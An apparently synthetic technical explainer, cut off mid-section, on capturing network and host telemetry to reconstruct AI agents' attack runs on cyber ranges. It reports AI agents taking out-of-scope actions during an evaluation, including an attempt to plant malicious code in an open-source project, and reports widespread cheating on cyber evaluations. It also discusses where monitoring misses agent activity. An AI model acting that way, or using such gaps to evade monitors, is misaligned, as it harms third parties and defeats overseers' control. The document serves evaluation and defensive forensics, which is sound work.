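# Full telemetry capture for reconstructing AI attack runs

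## What a full record contains, and why alerts and scores are not enough

To measure how well an AI system can break into computers, evaluators let it attack a *cyber range*, a network they own that was built for running attacks in testing or training. The attacker is an *agent*, a language model that uses tools in a loop. Ordinary software called the *scaffold* runs the loop. It sends the model a prompt, and the model responds with a *tool call*, a single action such as a shell command. The scaffold runs the command on a machine in the range and returns the output, and the model picks its next command. An *attack run* is one attempt from start to stop, by one agent or a group of them.

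Published results usually give a score for each run, but evaluators can keep much more. The network and the machines produce *telemetry*, records of activity that do not depend on what the agent reports, and the scaffold keeps its own log. Anyone with these records can later write a *reconstruction*, an account of what happened in the run. Investigators do the same after a real break-in. The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes one such intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI's models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

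A range is an unusually good place to keep records because the evaluators control all of it. The owner can decide before the run what to collect and where, whereas a company investigating a break-in has only what its sensors happened to collect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds its ranges from virtual machines. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that simpler set-ups based on containers make it hard to host anything but Linux or to monitor the network realistically, while virtual machines on the institute's own servers give it deep control over the layout.

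### Three records of one login

The first kind of record comes from the network. Its fullest form is a *packet capture*, a stored copy of the packets that machines exchange, including headers and contents, usually in a pcap file. A *flow record* is far smaller. It has one line per connection, with the endpoints, ports, times and byte counts but none of the contents. An analyst can reconstruct a whole session from captured packets, although *Passive TCP reconstruction and forensic analysis with tcpflow* (Garfinkel and Shick, 2013) warns that lost and retransmitted packets complicate the job.

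A second kind comes from the machines. An operating system can write an *audit log* of events such as process starts, file access and connections. Many corporate machines also run *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which records activity on the machine and checks it for signs of an attack.

The third is the *transcript*, the scaffold's record of the run. It contains the prompts, the model's output, its written reasoning where the developer keeps it, and the tool calls and their results. No other record contains the agent's stated reasons for an action.

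In an invented example of a single step, an agent working from a machine at 10.0.5.20 has found a password for the account "mwebb" in an old backup script. It tries the password on a file server at 10.0.8.11 over SSH, the standard encrypted protocol for remote logins, and the password works.

| Record | What it would hold of this login |
|---|---|
| Packet capture | Every packet in both directions: the opening of the connection and the exchange of keys in readable form, then encrypted contents |
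| Flow record | 10.0.5.20 to 10.0.8.11, port 22, 14:03:07 to 14:09:41, 48 kB out, 310 kB back |
| Audit log on the agent's machine | The start of the SSH program, with its time, user and parent process |
| Audit log on the file server | A successful password login for "mwebb" from 10.0.5.20, the start of a shell under that account, and the files it then opened |
| Transcript | The model's remark that the password from the script may work elsewhere, the command, and the text that came back |
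| Alert log | Quite possibly nothing. If a rule covers logins from unfamiliar machines: one line with the time, the rule's name, the account and the server |

An analyst with only the network record would know that two machines communicated for six and a half minutes, but not which account was involved. The file server's log identifies the account, but on its own the entry looks like normal employee activity. The transcript shows that the agent found the password in a script. However, the transcript is the least reliable record of results, because a model can write that a login succeeded when the server's log shows that it failed.

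Stolen passwords are a fair example. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study that set model-driven attackers against model-driven defenders, found that every successful move from one machine to another relied on credentials. Of an attacker's steps, these most resemble legitimate use.

### Events and alerts

Each line in an audit log records an event, such as a program starting, someone opening a file, or a connection closing. An *alert* is a notice that a security product raises when telemetry matches a detection rule or a statistical model of suspicious behaviour. Activity that matches no existing rule or model can therefore be logged without raising an alert.

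An alert log omits any action that matched no rule. It also omits most failed attempts. For example, if a rule fires at five wrong passwords in a minute, an agent that tries two and moves on produces two events but no alert. The log can also lose the order of steps, since a product may combine twenty events into one alert or raise the alert only when the last event of a pattern arrives. An empty alert log looks the same whether nothing happened, no rule applied or the sensor had stopped working.

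In July 2026, AISI engineers let agents search a staging copy of the institute's research platform for misconfigurations. The copy's detection systems exactly mirrored those of the live platform. All the models found problems worth fixing, but a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, so someone who had only its alerts would have concluded that nobody had been there. This result covers only that one product (AISI also ran a more advanced monitor), and the exercise was a search for weaknesses, not a full intrusion.

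*Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which tested agents as stand-ins for human attackers, identifies the same gap. Its traces contain repeated use of PowerShell (the Windows command shell) and attempts to access stored credentials. Both correspond directly to what EDR products and other standard monitoring tools record. The paper leaves to later work which of these behaviours would raise a confident alert and which would be missed.

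Even when an alert fires, it may show only part of what happened. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July 2026. Staff stopped every run within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation using automated transcript scans and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 runs, going back to 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The alert led staff to the right evaluation three days after the behaviour began, but they needed the review to learn how many actions there were, what they were and which models took them. AISI says its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitor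 built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

An agent's attack can fill the logs and still trigger no alert if the activity matches no rule. *Noisiness* is how much recorded activity an attack causes beyond what the network would have shown without it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 judgement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This is consistent with the alerting system in AISI's exercise raising no alerts, because "easy to detect" describes what a competent defender could find in the telemetry, while an alert log contains only what one product found.

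### What a completion score leaves out

The simplest score comes from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag, on a vulnerable server. Grading is easy because a program compares the agent's answer with the flag, and the result is yes or no. Ghanem pointed out that a yes-or-no score gives little sense of progress, so evaluators start reading the logs to see how far the agent got, or break the task into checkpoints.

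AISI's range "The Last Ones" uses checkpoints to score a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring as continuous progress through nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If the three finished runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. The score doesn't show whether those seven all stopped at the same obstacle, how many commands failed on the way, or which steps a defender would have noticed.

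A failing score can be just as misleading. The same model did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure doesn't show whether it was good or bad at attacking industrial systems. Finding this out required checking where the runs ended, which the score does not show.

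Checkpoints also presuppose a planned route to the goal, and AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", made public on 1 December 2026, was built without one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the objective as recovering one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but scoring it on that objective gives only a yes or a no. More realistic ranges thus push the score back towards the binary flag, and without a list of expected steps, the records become the only way to learn what the agent did.

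On the same range, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. However, a configuration mistake had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The runs are still strong evidence of what the models can do once inside, but weaker evidence of whether they can get in, and a score of 12 out of 12 doesn't show that difference.

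### Ranges without defenders

How visible an attack was matters most when somebody might have stopped it, but most of AISI's published results come from ranges where nobody could. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems. An agent in such a range loses nothing by scanning every machine at full speed or trying a password everywhere, so it can score high no matter how noisy its attack is.

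In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the targets as "small, undefended enterprise networks" and listed active cyber defences among the planned additions. In July, AISI repeated that the targets lacked defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for triggering alerts. Zero Energy then added some of the missing defences. According to Help Net Security, it ran automated endpoint protection, signed or encrypted its internal traffic and kept a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. It had no security operations centre (the team that watches alerts and acts on them), and neither a person nor an AI responded to incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, therefore cautioned that the results are not evidence that a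 model could evade a capable security team. The changes Mathur lists for the next version concern network isolation and the starting position, so whether a model could do this may remain unknown for a while.

Other work suggests that the absence of defenders makes a large difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases on static ranges and in 0 to 55 percent once defender agents took part. In one scenario, a defender running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, it tripled the time to compromise and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent. Results varied widely between scenarios, and every defender used the same untuned prompt, so these figures indicate the size of the effect only roughly. The paper identifies monitoring infrastructure as the critical variable. When a range has no defenders, stored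 telemetry is the nearest substitute, because an evaluator can at least check afterwards what a defender could have seen.

### What evaluators keep the record for

Evaluators use a full record to answer three questions. One is what path the agent took. The *intrusion path* is the chain of actions from first access to goal. To rebuild it, an analyst needs the failed and unremarkable steps as well as the successful ones, in order, with the machine and account for each.

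Another is how visible the agent was. Ghanem called the ability to avoid a monitoring system "probably the first thing" he would want to check in an evaluation of this kind. He also thought defenders could learn from the logs how to detect this kind of behaviour on their own networks.

The last question is whether the agent earned its result as intended. An agent may reach the goal through a flaw in the range or by a route that the rules exclude, and the score will still count it as a success. This is common enough to check for routinely. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators' errors matter here too, since accidentally giving the agent a head start also distorts the score.

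An evaluator seldom knows before a run which packet or process will matter. Investigators of network traffic have long had the same problem, and since at least 2002 they have distinguished two approaches. In "catch it as you can", a recorder writes all the traffic at some point in the network to disk for later analysis, which takes a lot of storage. In "stop, look and listen", a program examines each packet in memory as it passes and saves only selected information, which takes less storage but a faster processor. Alerting works the second way, but reconstruction depends on the first because a packet is gone once the network has delivered it. Analysts can answer a question that comes up a week after the run only if a recorder stored the traffic at the time.

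## Recording the network: packet capture

A packet recorder stores only the traffic that passes the point where it sits, so range owners first have to choose where to copy traffic from. They usually have four options. A switch, which connects the machines on a network segment, can copy traffic from its other ports to a *mirror port*, where the recorder listens. An *inline tap* sits in the middle of a cable and copies whatever passes between the two ends. If the range consists of virtual machines, software in the physical server acts as a *virtual switch*, which can also mirror traffic. Any machine can also record the traffic on its own network interfaces with a program such as tcpdump.

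The gateway, the router that connects a network to the outside, is the easiest place to record. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a plan for testing AI systems on defensive work, supplies the AI system with packet captures from a boundary router. These captures can show an attacker arriving and data leaving, but they miss an attacker moving between two machines on the same segment, because the switch delivers those packets without sending them through the router.

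| Traffic | Tap at the gateway | Mirror port on a physical switch | Virtual switch | The machine's own interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one segment to another, through the gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Between two physical servers on one segment | No | Yes | Only if one end is a virtual machine attached to it | Yes |
| Between two virtual machines on one server and one segment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
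| Between two containers on one machine | No | No | No | Only on the containers' interfaces or the bridge between them |
| Between two programs on one machine | No | No | No | Only on the loopback interface |

The last two rows are the easiest to overlook. Containers on the same machine exchange packets over a software bridge in the shared operating system, so the packets never reach the machine's network card. Two programs on the same machine communicate over *loopback*, an internal address whose traffic stays on the machine. Administrators often make a database listen only on loopback for safety. If an agent gets a shell on that machine and queries the database, a recorder elsewhere on the network stores neither the query nor the answer, though it may store some of the data later if the agent sends it to another machine.

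The owner can cover containers by recording inside each one's *network namespace*, its private set of interfaces and addresses. To build *ANT*, a dataset of agents' network traffic, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave every task its own namespace, so that concurrent tasks didn't interfere with each other, and used tcpdump to store all packets in and out. For a range built from virtual machines, the owner could cover all five rows by mirroring every virtual switch and adding recorders on the machines that run containers or local databases.

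### What a capture file contains

*PCAP Capture File Format* (Harris and Richardson, 2026) describes the format that tcpdump reads and writes. A pcap file starts with a 24-byte header that gives the timestamp precision, the type of network link and the *snapshot length*, which is the largest number of bytes the recorder will store from any one packet. The rest of the file contains one record per packet. Each record has a 16-byte header with four numbers: the time in whole seconds since the start of 1970, the fraction of a second, the number of bytes stored and the number of bytes in the original packet. If the last two numbers differ, the recorder cut the packet short. The stored bytes follow the header.

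The *conn.log* page in the manual for Zeek, an open-source program that turns traffic into logs, breaks down a real packet. The packet is 143 bytes long: 14 bytes of Ethernet header for delivery on the local segment, 20 bytes of IP header with the two machines' addresses, 32 bytes of TCP header with the ports and sequence numbers, and 77 bytes of contents. It would take up 159 bytes in a pcap file. The contents are an unencrypted web request, so an analyst can read the site (testmyids.com), the page (the front page) and the self-reported name of the requesting program (version 7.47.0 of curl, a command-line download tool).

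A pcap file can hold only one type of link and often has no way to indicate which interface a packet came from, so a range owner with ten capture points usually ends up with at least ten files. Harris and Richardson are publishing the format as "Historic" because it has a successor, pcapng. In pcapng, every standard packet record carries an interface number (Tuexen, 2026). Optional fields can give the number of packets lost since the previous one, a firewall's decision about the packet, and an identifier shared by all copies of the same packet. The identifier prevents double counting when a router records a packet on the way in and again on the way out, after changing its header.

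### From packets to sessions and files

To rebuild a session, a program first groups packets by their two addresses, two ports and protocol. TCP, the protocol that carries most web and login traffic, numbers the bytes that each side sends. The 77-byte request above starts at byte 1 of its stream, so the next new data from that machine must start at byte 78. The program sorts the packets by these numbers, discards repeats and marks any gaps, which produces two streams of bytes, one for each direction.

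A parser then reads the streams according to the rules of the application protocol. In a web download, the server's reply starts with headers that usually give the type and length of what follows, and the rest is the file. The parser undoes any compression and writes the file to disk. According to a field list from ICIR, a Berkeley internet research centre, the program Zeek logs which machines sent and received each file, the connections that carried it, its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) and, if extraction is switched on, the name of the saved copy. Instead of reading through the traffic, an evaluator can use the hash to check whether an agent took the planted secret file.

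Even a few missing packets can seriously impair analysis. Zeek counts the bytes missing from each connection, and according to its reference manual, protocol analysis will normally fail if that count is above zero.

### One attack at three levels of detail

Full packets are the most detailed network record, and flow records are the least detailed. *Protocol logs* fall between them. A program such as Zeek reads packet contents as they pass and logs selected fields, such as the address of a requested page. Zeek also writes a connection log, whose entries are flow records with extra fields.

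In an invented attack, an agent at 10.0.5.20 scans 1,000 ports on a web server at 10.0.8.30 and finds three open. It then submits a form on the site's reports page, and the form's contents exploit a flaw to make the server pack its customer records into an archive. The agent downloads the archive. None of the traffic is encrypted.

| Step | Flow records | Protocol logs | Full packets |
|---|---|---|---|
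| Port scan | 1,000 very short connections within seconds, 997 of them rejected | Nothing more, since no application data passed | About 2,000 packets, with header details that can help to identify the scanning tool |
| Web exploit | One connection to port 80: 2 kB out, 600 bytes back | A form submission to the reports page, with its size and the server's response code | The complete request, including the exploit, and the complete reply |
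| File download | One connection to port 80: 300 bytes out, 2.1 MB back | A request for the archive, with the file's type, size and hash | The archive itself |

The scan is obvious even in the flow records. Zeek gives every connection a state: REJ if the target rejected the attempt, S0 if no reply came, and SF if the connection opened and closed normally. Ordinary users rarely produce hundreds of REJ or S0 lines against one server. But the exploit looks like any customer submitting a form in those records. The protocol log shows which page the agent used, but Zeek's standard web log doesn't include the text of a submitted form, so only the packets show what the agent sent.

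Flow records are enough to determine how many machines an agent contacted, how fast it scanned and how much data it moved. Protocol logs are suited to tracking its progress. For example, an evaluator can find where 50 runs got stuck by counting the requests to each page and the error codes that came back. The evaluator needs packets to determine which flaw the agent used, whether it copied a public exploit or changed it, and whether a particular detection rule would have matched.

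An evaluator can also produce the other two records from stored packets later, but can't recover packets from a flow record. Zeek can process a stored capture as well as live traffic, so the evaluator can write a new rule next year and run it on this year's attacks.

### What encryption hides

Most web traffic now uses TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. If the web server in the example used it, the flow records would look much the same, but the page addresses, the exploit and the archive would disappear from the other two columns. The same problem arises inside ranges such as AISI's Zero Energy, which signed or encrypted its internal traffic.

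In a TLS session, the addresses, ports, times and packet sizes stay readable, and so does the client's opening message. This message normally includes the name of the server it is contacting, although a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name. It also lists the encryption methods that the client supports, in an order that depends on the client's software. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), fingerprints computed from this message, known as JA3 and JA4, characterise the software library that opened the connection. An analyst could use them to notice that an agent had switched from a command-line tool to its own Python script. They don't identify a program with certainty, because many programs share a library.

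Packet sizes and timing also carry information. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that timing and volume alone were enough to distinguish kinds of agent behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a system called AgentPrint that identified which agent had produced a traffic trace with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). These methods classify traffic but can't recover the text of an exploit.

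### Getting the contents back

A range owner controls the machines at both ends of a connection and can therefore arrange to read encrypted traffic, for example by having the software log its session keys. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) documents the log format that many TLS programs already use. Each line has a label, a 32-byte random number and a secret. The random number also appears unencrypted at the start of the captured connection, so an analyst's program can match each secret to the right session and decrypt it. The secrets alone may not be enough, because the file doesn't record which encryption method the two sides agreed on. The packet recorder should be running before the connection opens so that it captures this agreement.

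A pcapng file can store decryption keys alongside the packets, in a block that accepts keys for TLS, SSH and several other protocols. Wu requested support for this block in Wireshark, a widely used packet analyser, in *Support for pcapng DSB (Decryption Secrets Block)*, and the developers have marked the request as completed. If the file included the SSH keys, the login with the stolen "mwebb" password would also be readable.

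Key logging leaves the packets on the wire unchanged, which is good for realism. But it works only for programs that support it, and an agent may write or bring a tool that doesn't. Since both ends of a TLS session hold the same secrets, the owner can fill much of this gap by logging keys on the range's servers, which covers every client that connects to them. This doesn't cover an encrypted channel between two of the agent's own programs, because neither end will log its keys.

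The key file is also a hazard. Thomson and colleagues rule out the mechanism for production systems because anyone with the file can decrypt the recorded sessions and may be able to insert data into live ones. This restriction need not apply to a range, which holds only test data, but an agent that found the file on a server would have a shortcut that no real network should offer. Programs commonly turn on key logging through an environment variable, which an agent with access to the machine might read and could take as a sign of a test. Sending the secrets straight to a collector outside the range removes the file, but the agent might still see the variable.

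The other way is an *interception proxy*. The proxy ends the client's TLS session, reads the contents, and opens a second session to the server. To avoid warnings, the owner has to install the proxy's certificate authority (the body that vouches for a server's identity) on every client. The proxy can handle programs that don't log keys, but it changes the test more than key logging does. The server receives the proxy's TLS fingerprint instead of the agent's. Programs that accept only one specific certificate can't connect through it. The proxy may also correct or reject a malformed request, causing an exploit to fail for a reason unrelated to the server's defences.

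How much this matters depends on where the proxy is. Many companies inspect outgoing web traffic this way, so a proxy at the gateway can make the range more realistic, but one between every pair of internal servers would be unusual. For most ranges, key logging on the servers is the better choice for internal traffic, with a proxy only for outgoing traffic.

### What packets show about an agent

Packets precisely record the order in which an agent worked. They show which machines it scanned first, whether it tried every port or only a few common ones, and whether it went straight from a discovery to an attack. They also show repeated attempts, as long as the analyst separates the agent's retries from TCP retransmissions. When a packet gets lost, TCP sends the same bytes again with the same sequence numbers, and Zeek marks such connections with a "t" in its history field. An agent that retries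 an exploit sends a new request, often with small changes.

Timing is harder to interpret. An agent's traffic tends to come in bursts, with pauses while the scaffold waits for the model to choose the next command. Li and colleagues saw bursts near the start of each new step in a task. But a silence of 40 seconds could mean that the model was generating text, that a command was running locally or that the agent had chosen to wait. If the scaffold runs on the recorded network, the capture also includes its calls to the model, which help show which of these happened. In two of the five types of task that Li and colleagues recorded, these calls made up 57 and 59 percent of the traffic. An evaluator measuring how visible an attack was has to leave them out.

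The byte count in each direction gives a first estimate of how much data was stolen. Compression makes this estimate too low, and repeated downloads make it too high. If the capture includes the contents, the analyst can compare file hashes to identify exactly which files left the network.

Li and colleagues also tested how much an outsider could learn without decrypting anything. They recorded 3,114 runs, matched the packets to the agents' session logs by time, and gave 13 existing classification methods only packet headers, sizes, directions and timing, with the addresses hidden. All 13 were more than 90 percent accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but this means little because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, and labelling every run harmless would also have scored 90 percent. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

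Four of the methods detected nearly all of the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or worked on evading a sandbox. Scanning a website and injecting commands into it produce unusual traffic, while writing harmful code produces much the same traffic as writing harmless code. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 malicious test runs across three tasks. Eight methods also tried to classify individual steps into 47 types of action, and were right 36 to 46 percent of the time. These numbers describe the worst case, since a range owner who knows every address and holds the keys can do much better.

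Even decrypted packets don't show which process sent them. A source address identifies a machine, but the traffic could have come from the agent's shell, a script it started an hour earlier or ordinary background software. Packets from several agents sharing one attack machine carry the same address. If an agent sends its traffic through a server it has already taken over, the packets that reach the next target carry that server's address. The pcapng format has an optional field for a process number, but a tap or a switch can't fill it in. Even a recorder on the machine itself may only be able to list several processes that could have sent the packet.

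Host records can supply the process, but investigators may miss attack actions if they drop the network records in exchange. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models investigate reconstructed intrusions with either the full logs or only the endpoint logs. With only the endpoint logs, the share of attack actions that the models backed with sufficient evidence fell by just 1.6 percentage points. However, 35.5 percent of the actions they had covered with the full logs lost that support, even though the endpoint logs still contained enough to prove them. The overall drop was small because the models supported other actions that they had not supported with the full logs. This is modest evidence for keeping network records, since a better investigator might have found the same actions in the endpoint logs.

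Packet captures also don't show why an agent did something. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent rescanned machines. The paper attributes this to the compression of the agent's earlier context, which had discarded its scan results and some of the passwords it had found. The second scan would look the same in a packet capture if the agent had been checking for changes or had been careless.

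## Recording the hosts: audit events and provenance graphs

Packets can show that a web server sent 2.1 MB to an agent's machine, but only the server can record which program sent the data and which file that program had read first. To open a file, start another program or send data, a program has to make a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A recorder that logs system calls therefore captures an agent's effects on files, processes and connections, even if the agent wrote its own tools or encrypted its traffic. It doesn't capture what a program does in its own memory between calls, and this gap causes most of the problems with host evidence.

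### Collecting events on Linux and Windows

The Linux kernel includes an *audit framework*. The range owner loads rules, such as one that covers every program start, and the kernel checks system calls against them. A background program, auditd, writes records of the matching calls to disk. Without any added rules, the framework records logins and little else.

One action often produces several records. For a program start, one record has the process and user, another has the command's arguments, and others have file paths. A parser has to join them by their shared serial number. The record of a read or write identifies the file only by a *file descriptor*, a small number that the kernel assigned when the process opened the file. An analyst can't tell which file that number refers to unless the log also shows the file being opened, so the owner should load the rules before starting the agent.

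With *eBPF*, the owner can load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel checks that each one is safe, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start of a process. An eBPF program can look up which container the process belongs to, drop uninteresting events and pass on only selected fields. But the log will contain only what the program's author thought to collect, and events can be lost if they arrive faster than the collector reads them.

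*Whole-system provenance* recorders aim to record everything. The best known, CamFlow, dates from 2017 and records activity at the points where the kernel decides whether a process may access something, so it covers channels such as pipes, which carry one program's output to another. It also produces a graph directly, so nobody has to convert log lines later. CamFlow requires a modified kernel, which is easy to install in a range but makes the machines less like an ordinary company's.

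Owners can combine these methods. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) used auditd, eBPF, the system-call recorder Sysdig and two Linux services that report file changes, all on the same machines.

On Windows, the equivalent data comes mostly from *Event Tracing for Windows* (ETW). Parts of the kernel and many applications, called providers, emit events. The owner starts a session that selects some of the providers, and a collecting program reads their events. *Sysmon*, a free Microsoft tool, is easier to set up. It installs a driver and a service that write selected events to the Windows event log. Its process-start event includes the full command line, a hash of the program, the parent process and an identifier that stays unique even when Windows reuses the process number.

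However, Sysmon has no event for an ordinary file read. An evaluator who relied on it could see that an agent created an archive but not which documents went into it, so a range also needs ETW's file events or the output of ProcMon, Microsoft's process monitor.

### What each event has to contain

For every change, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the subject (the acting process), its lineage, the operation, the object and the outcome. To trace an intrusion, an analyst also needs to know when each change happened and on which machine.

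| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Time, precise enough to order events | The analyst can't tell whether a process read a file before or after the agent changed it |
| Machine | Process numbers and file paths from different machines get mixed up |
| Acting process: number, start time, program, arguments, user | The system reuses process numbers, so two unrelated programs can look like one |
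| Parent process | A command has no link to the shell that started it |
| Operation | Reads and writes pass information in opposite directions, so the direction is unknown |
| Object: for a file, its path and file-system number; for a connection, both addresses and ports | A renamed file looks like a new one, and the analyst can't match the two ends of a connection |
| Outcome | Failed attempts look like successes |

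Most raw log lines add nothing to such a list. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) recorded short attacks and harmless activity with auditd and ProcMon. One five-minute scenario produced 1,229,728 raw lines, which they reduced to 5,198 by converting the log into relations between processes, files and connections.

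### The provenance graph

A set of such relations forms a *provenance graph*, which is a directed graph G = (V, E). The nodes V are processes, files and sockets, where a socket is a program's end of a network connection. An edge (u, v, op, t) in E means that operation op at time t allowed u to influence v.

Each edge points in the direction of influence, which isn't always the direction of the action. Writing a file creates an edge from the process to the file, while reading one creates an edge from the file to the process, because the contents may change what the process does next. Starting a program creates an edge from the parent process to the child. Some tools always draw the edge from the acting process to the object, so an analyst has to reverse their read edges before tracing anything.

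Node u could have influenced node v if a path leads from u to v along which the event times never decrease. What a process reads from a file at 10:00 can't depend on what another process writes to that file at 10:05. Such a path shows only possible influence, since a process may read a file and ignore its contents.

### Tracing backwards

In 2003, King and Chen, in *Backtracking Intrusions*, described a tool called BackTracker that finds how an intruder got in. The analyst gives it a *detection point*, such as a changed system file or a suspicious process. It then works through the log in reverse:

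1. Put the detection point in an empty graph. Its time limit is the earliest time at which the analyst knows that something was wrong with it.
2. Take the latest event in the log that is still unread. Call its source u, its target v and its time t.
3. If v isn't in the graph, or if t is later than v's time limit, skip the event. It happened too late to matter or affected something irrelevant.
4. Otherwise, add the edge from u to v. If u is new to the graph, add it with t as its time limit.
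5. Repeat from step 2 until the log runs out.

The time limit in step 4 keeps the graph small. If a process mattered because of what it did at time 6, only things that reached it before then can have contributed.

Some events last for a while, such as two processes sharing memory. An event that runs from time x to time y counts if x is before v's limit. The limit for u then becomes the earlier of y and v's limit.

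In an invented attack on the web server at 10.0.8.30, an agent at 10.0.5.20 exploits a form, gets a shell, packs a customer file into an archive and uploads it to its own machine. The analyst notices the upload at time 12 and traces it back. The table is in time order, so the trace starts at the bottom.

| Time | Event | Edge | Result of the backward trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web server process receives a request from 10.0.5.20 | socket A → web server | Add socket A: the entry point |
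| 2 | The web server process starts a shell | web server → shell | Add the web server, limit 2 |
| 3 | A backup job writes customers.csv | backup job → customers.csv | Add the backup job, limit 3 |
| 4 | The shell starts tar, an archiving program | shell → tar | Add the edge; the shell is already there |
| 5 | tar reads customers.csv | customers.csv → tar | Add customers.csv, limit 5 |
| 6 | tar writes r.tgz | tar → r.tgz | Add tar, limit 6 |
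| 7 | The web server process receives a request from 10.0.7.4 | socket C → web server | Skip |
| 8 | The web server process sends a page to 10.0.7.4 | web server → socket C | Skip |
| 9 | The shell starts curl | shell → curl | Add the shell, limit 9 |
| 10 | curl reads r.tgz | r.tgz → curl | Add r.tgz, limit 10 |
| 11 | curl sends data to 10.0.5.20 | curl → socket B | Add curl, limit 11 |

The trace keeps nine of the eleven events. It skips event 7 because the web server isn't in the graph yet at that point. The web server enters at event 2 with a limit of 2, which still excludes event 7, because a request that arrived at time 7 can't have caused a shell that started at time 2.

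Only socket A and the backup job have nothing leading into them in the finished graph. Socket A is the likely entry point because only it brought in anything from outside the machine. The backup job influenced the archive by writing the data inside it, but had no part in the attack. The algorithm can't make that distinction, so an analyst has to.

Real logs are much larger. King and Chen left a vulnerable machine online as bait and recorded several real break-ins. The 24-hour log for one of them contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. The backward trace reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, which is still too many to read. A few filtering rules then reduced it to 24 objects and 28 events, and the remaining graph showed the intruder arriving through the web server and downloading a package of malicious programs.

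The rules hide files that nobody changed during the period, small helper programs, and a few system files that nearly every login reads and writes. Hiding the first two is fairly safe, but hiding the system files can conceal a real step in the attack if the intruder used one of them.

### Tracing forwards and between machines

Once the analyst knows the entry point, they must find out what else the intruder affected. King, Mao and colleagues reversed the algorithm to do this in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*. A *forward trace* reads the log from earliest to latest and keeps an event if its source is already in the graph and the event happened after the source became affected.

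In the example, a forward trace from socket A at time 1 reaches the web server, the shell, tar, the archive, curl and socket B. It also reaches socket C, because the web server sent a page to a customer at 10.0.7.4 after the attack, although the page was an ordinary one. The trace leaves out customers.csv, the file the agent stole, because the agent only read it. An analyst needs the forward trace to find what an intruder changed, and has to trace backwards from the data that left to find what the intruder took.

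King and colleagues also extended tracing to several machines. They matched each packet that one machine sent with its arrival at another, using the addresses and sequence numbers, and added an edge between the sending and receiving processes. To test this, they released a modified computer worm among four web servers that were also handling artificial customer traffic. The test produced 1.6 million events in 20 minutes. Starting from one suspicious process on one server, their tool traced the worm back to the server that was open to the internet, then forward to the other two.

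This works only on machines that the analyst controls, which in a range can include even the one on which the agent's commands run.

### Dependency explosion

The example was easy because the web server had handled just one request before it started the shell. If it had received 50,000 requests over the week before time 2, the backward trace would include all of them. The system calls don't show which request made the process start the shell, because that happened in the process's memory. Tracing tools therefore assume that every input may have influenced every later output, as *ProTracer* (2016) explains.

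This is called *dependency explosion*. Lee, Zhang and Xu demonstrated it with a staged attack in their 2013 paper, *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user kept an email program and Firefox open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. One email contained a link to a trojan, a malicious program in disguise, which the user downloaded and ran. The backward trace from the trojan led to Firefox and from there to 225 connections, any of which could have delivered the file.

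Picking the connection closest in time to the download didn't identify the malicious page. The closest connection went to Google, because Firefox handles many pages at once and saves files with a delay. Firefox had used 21 harmless connections between visiting the malicious page and writing the file.

### Splitting processes into units of work

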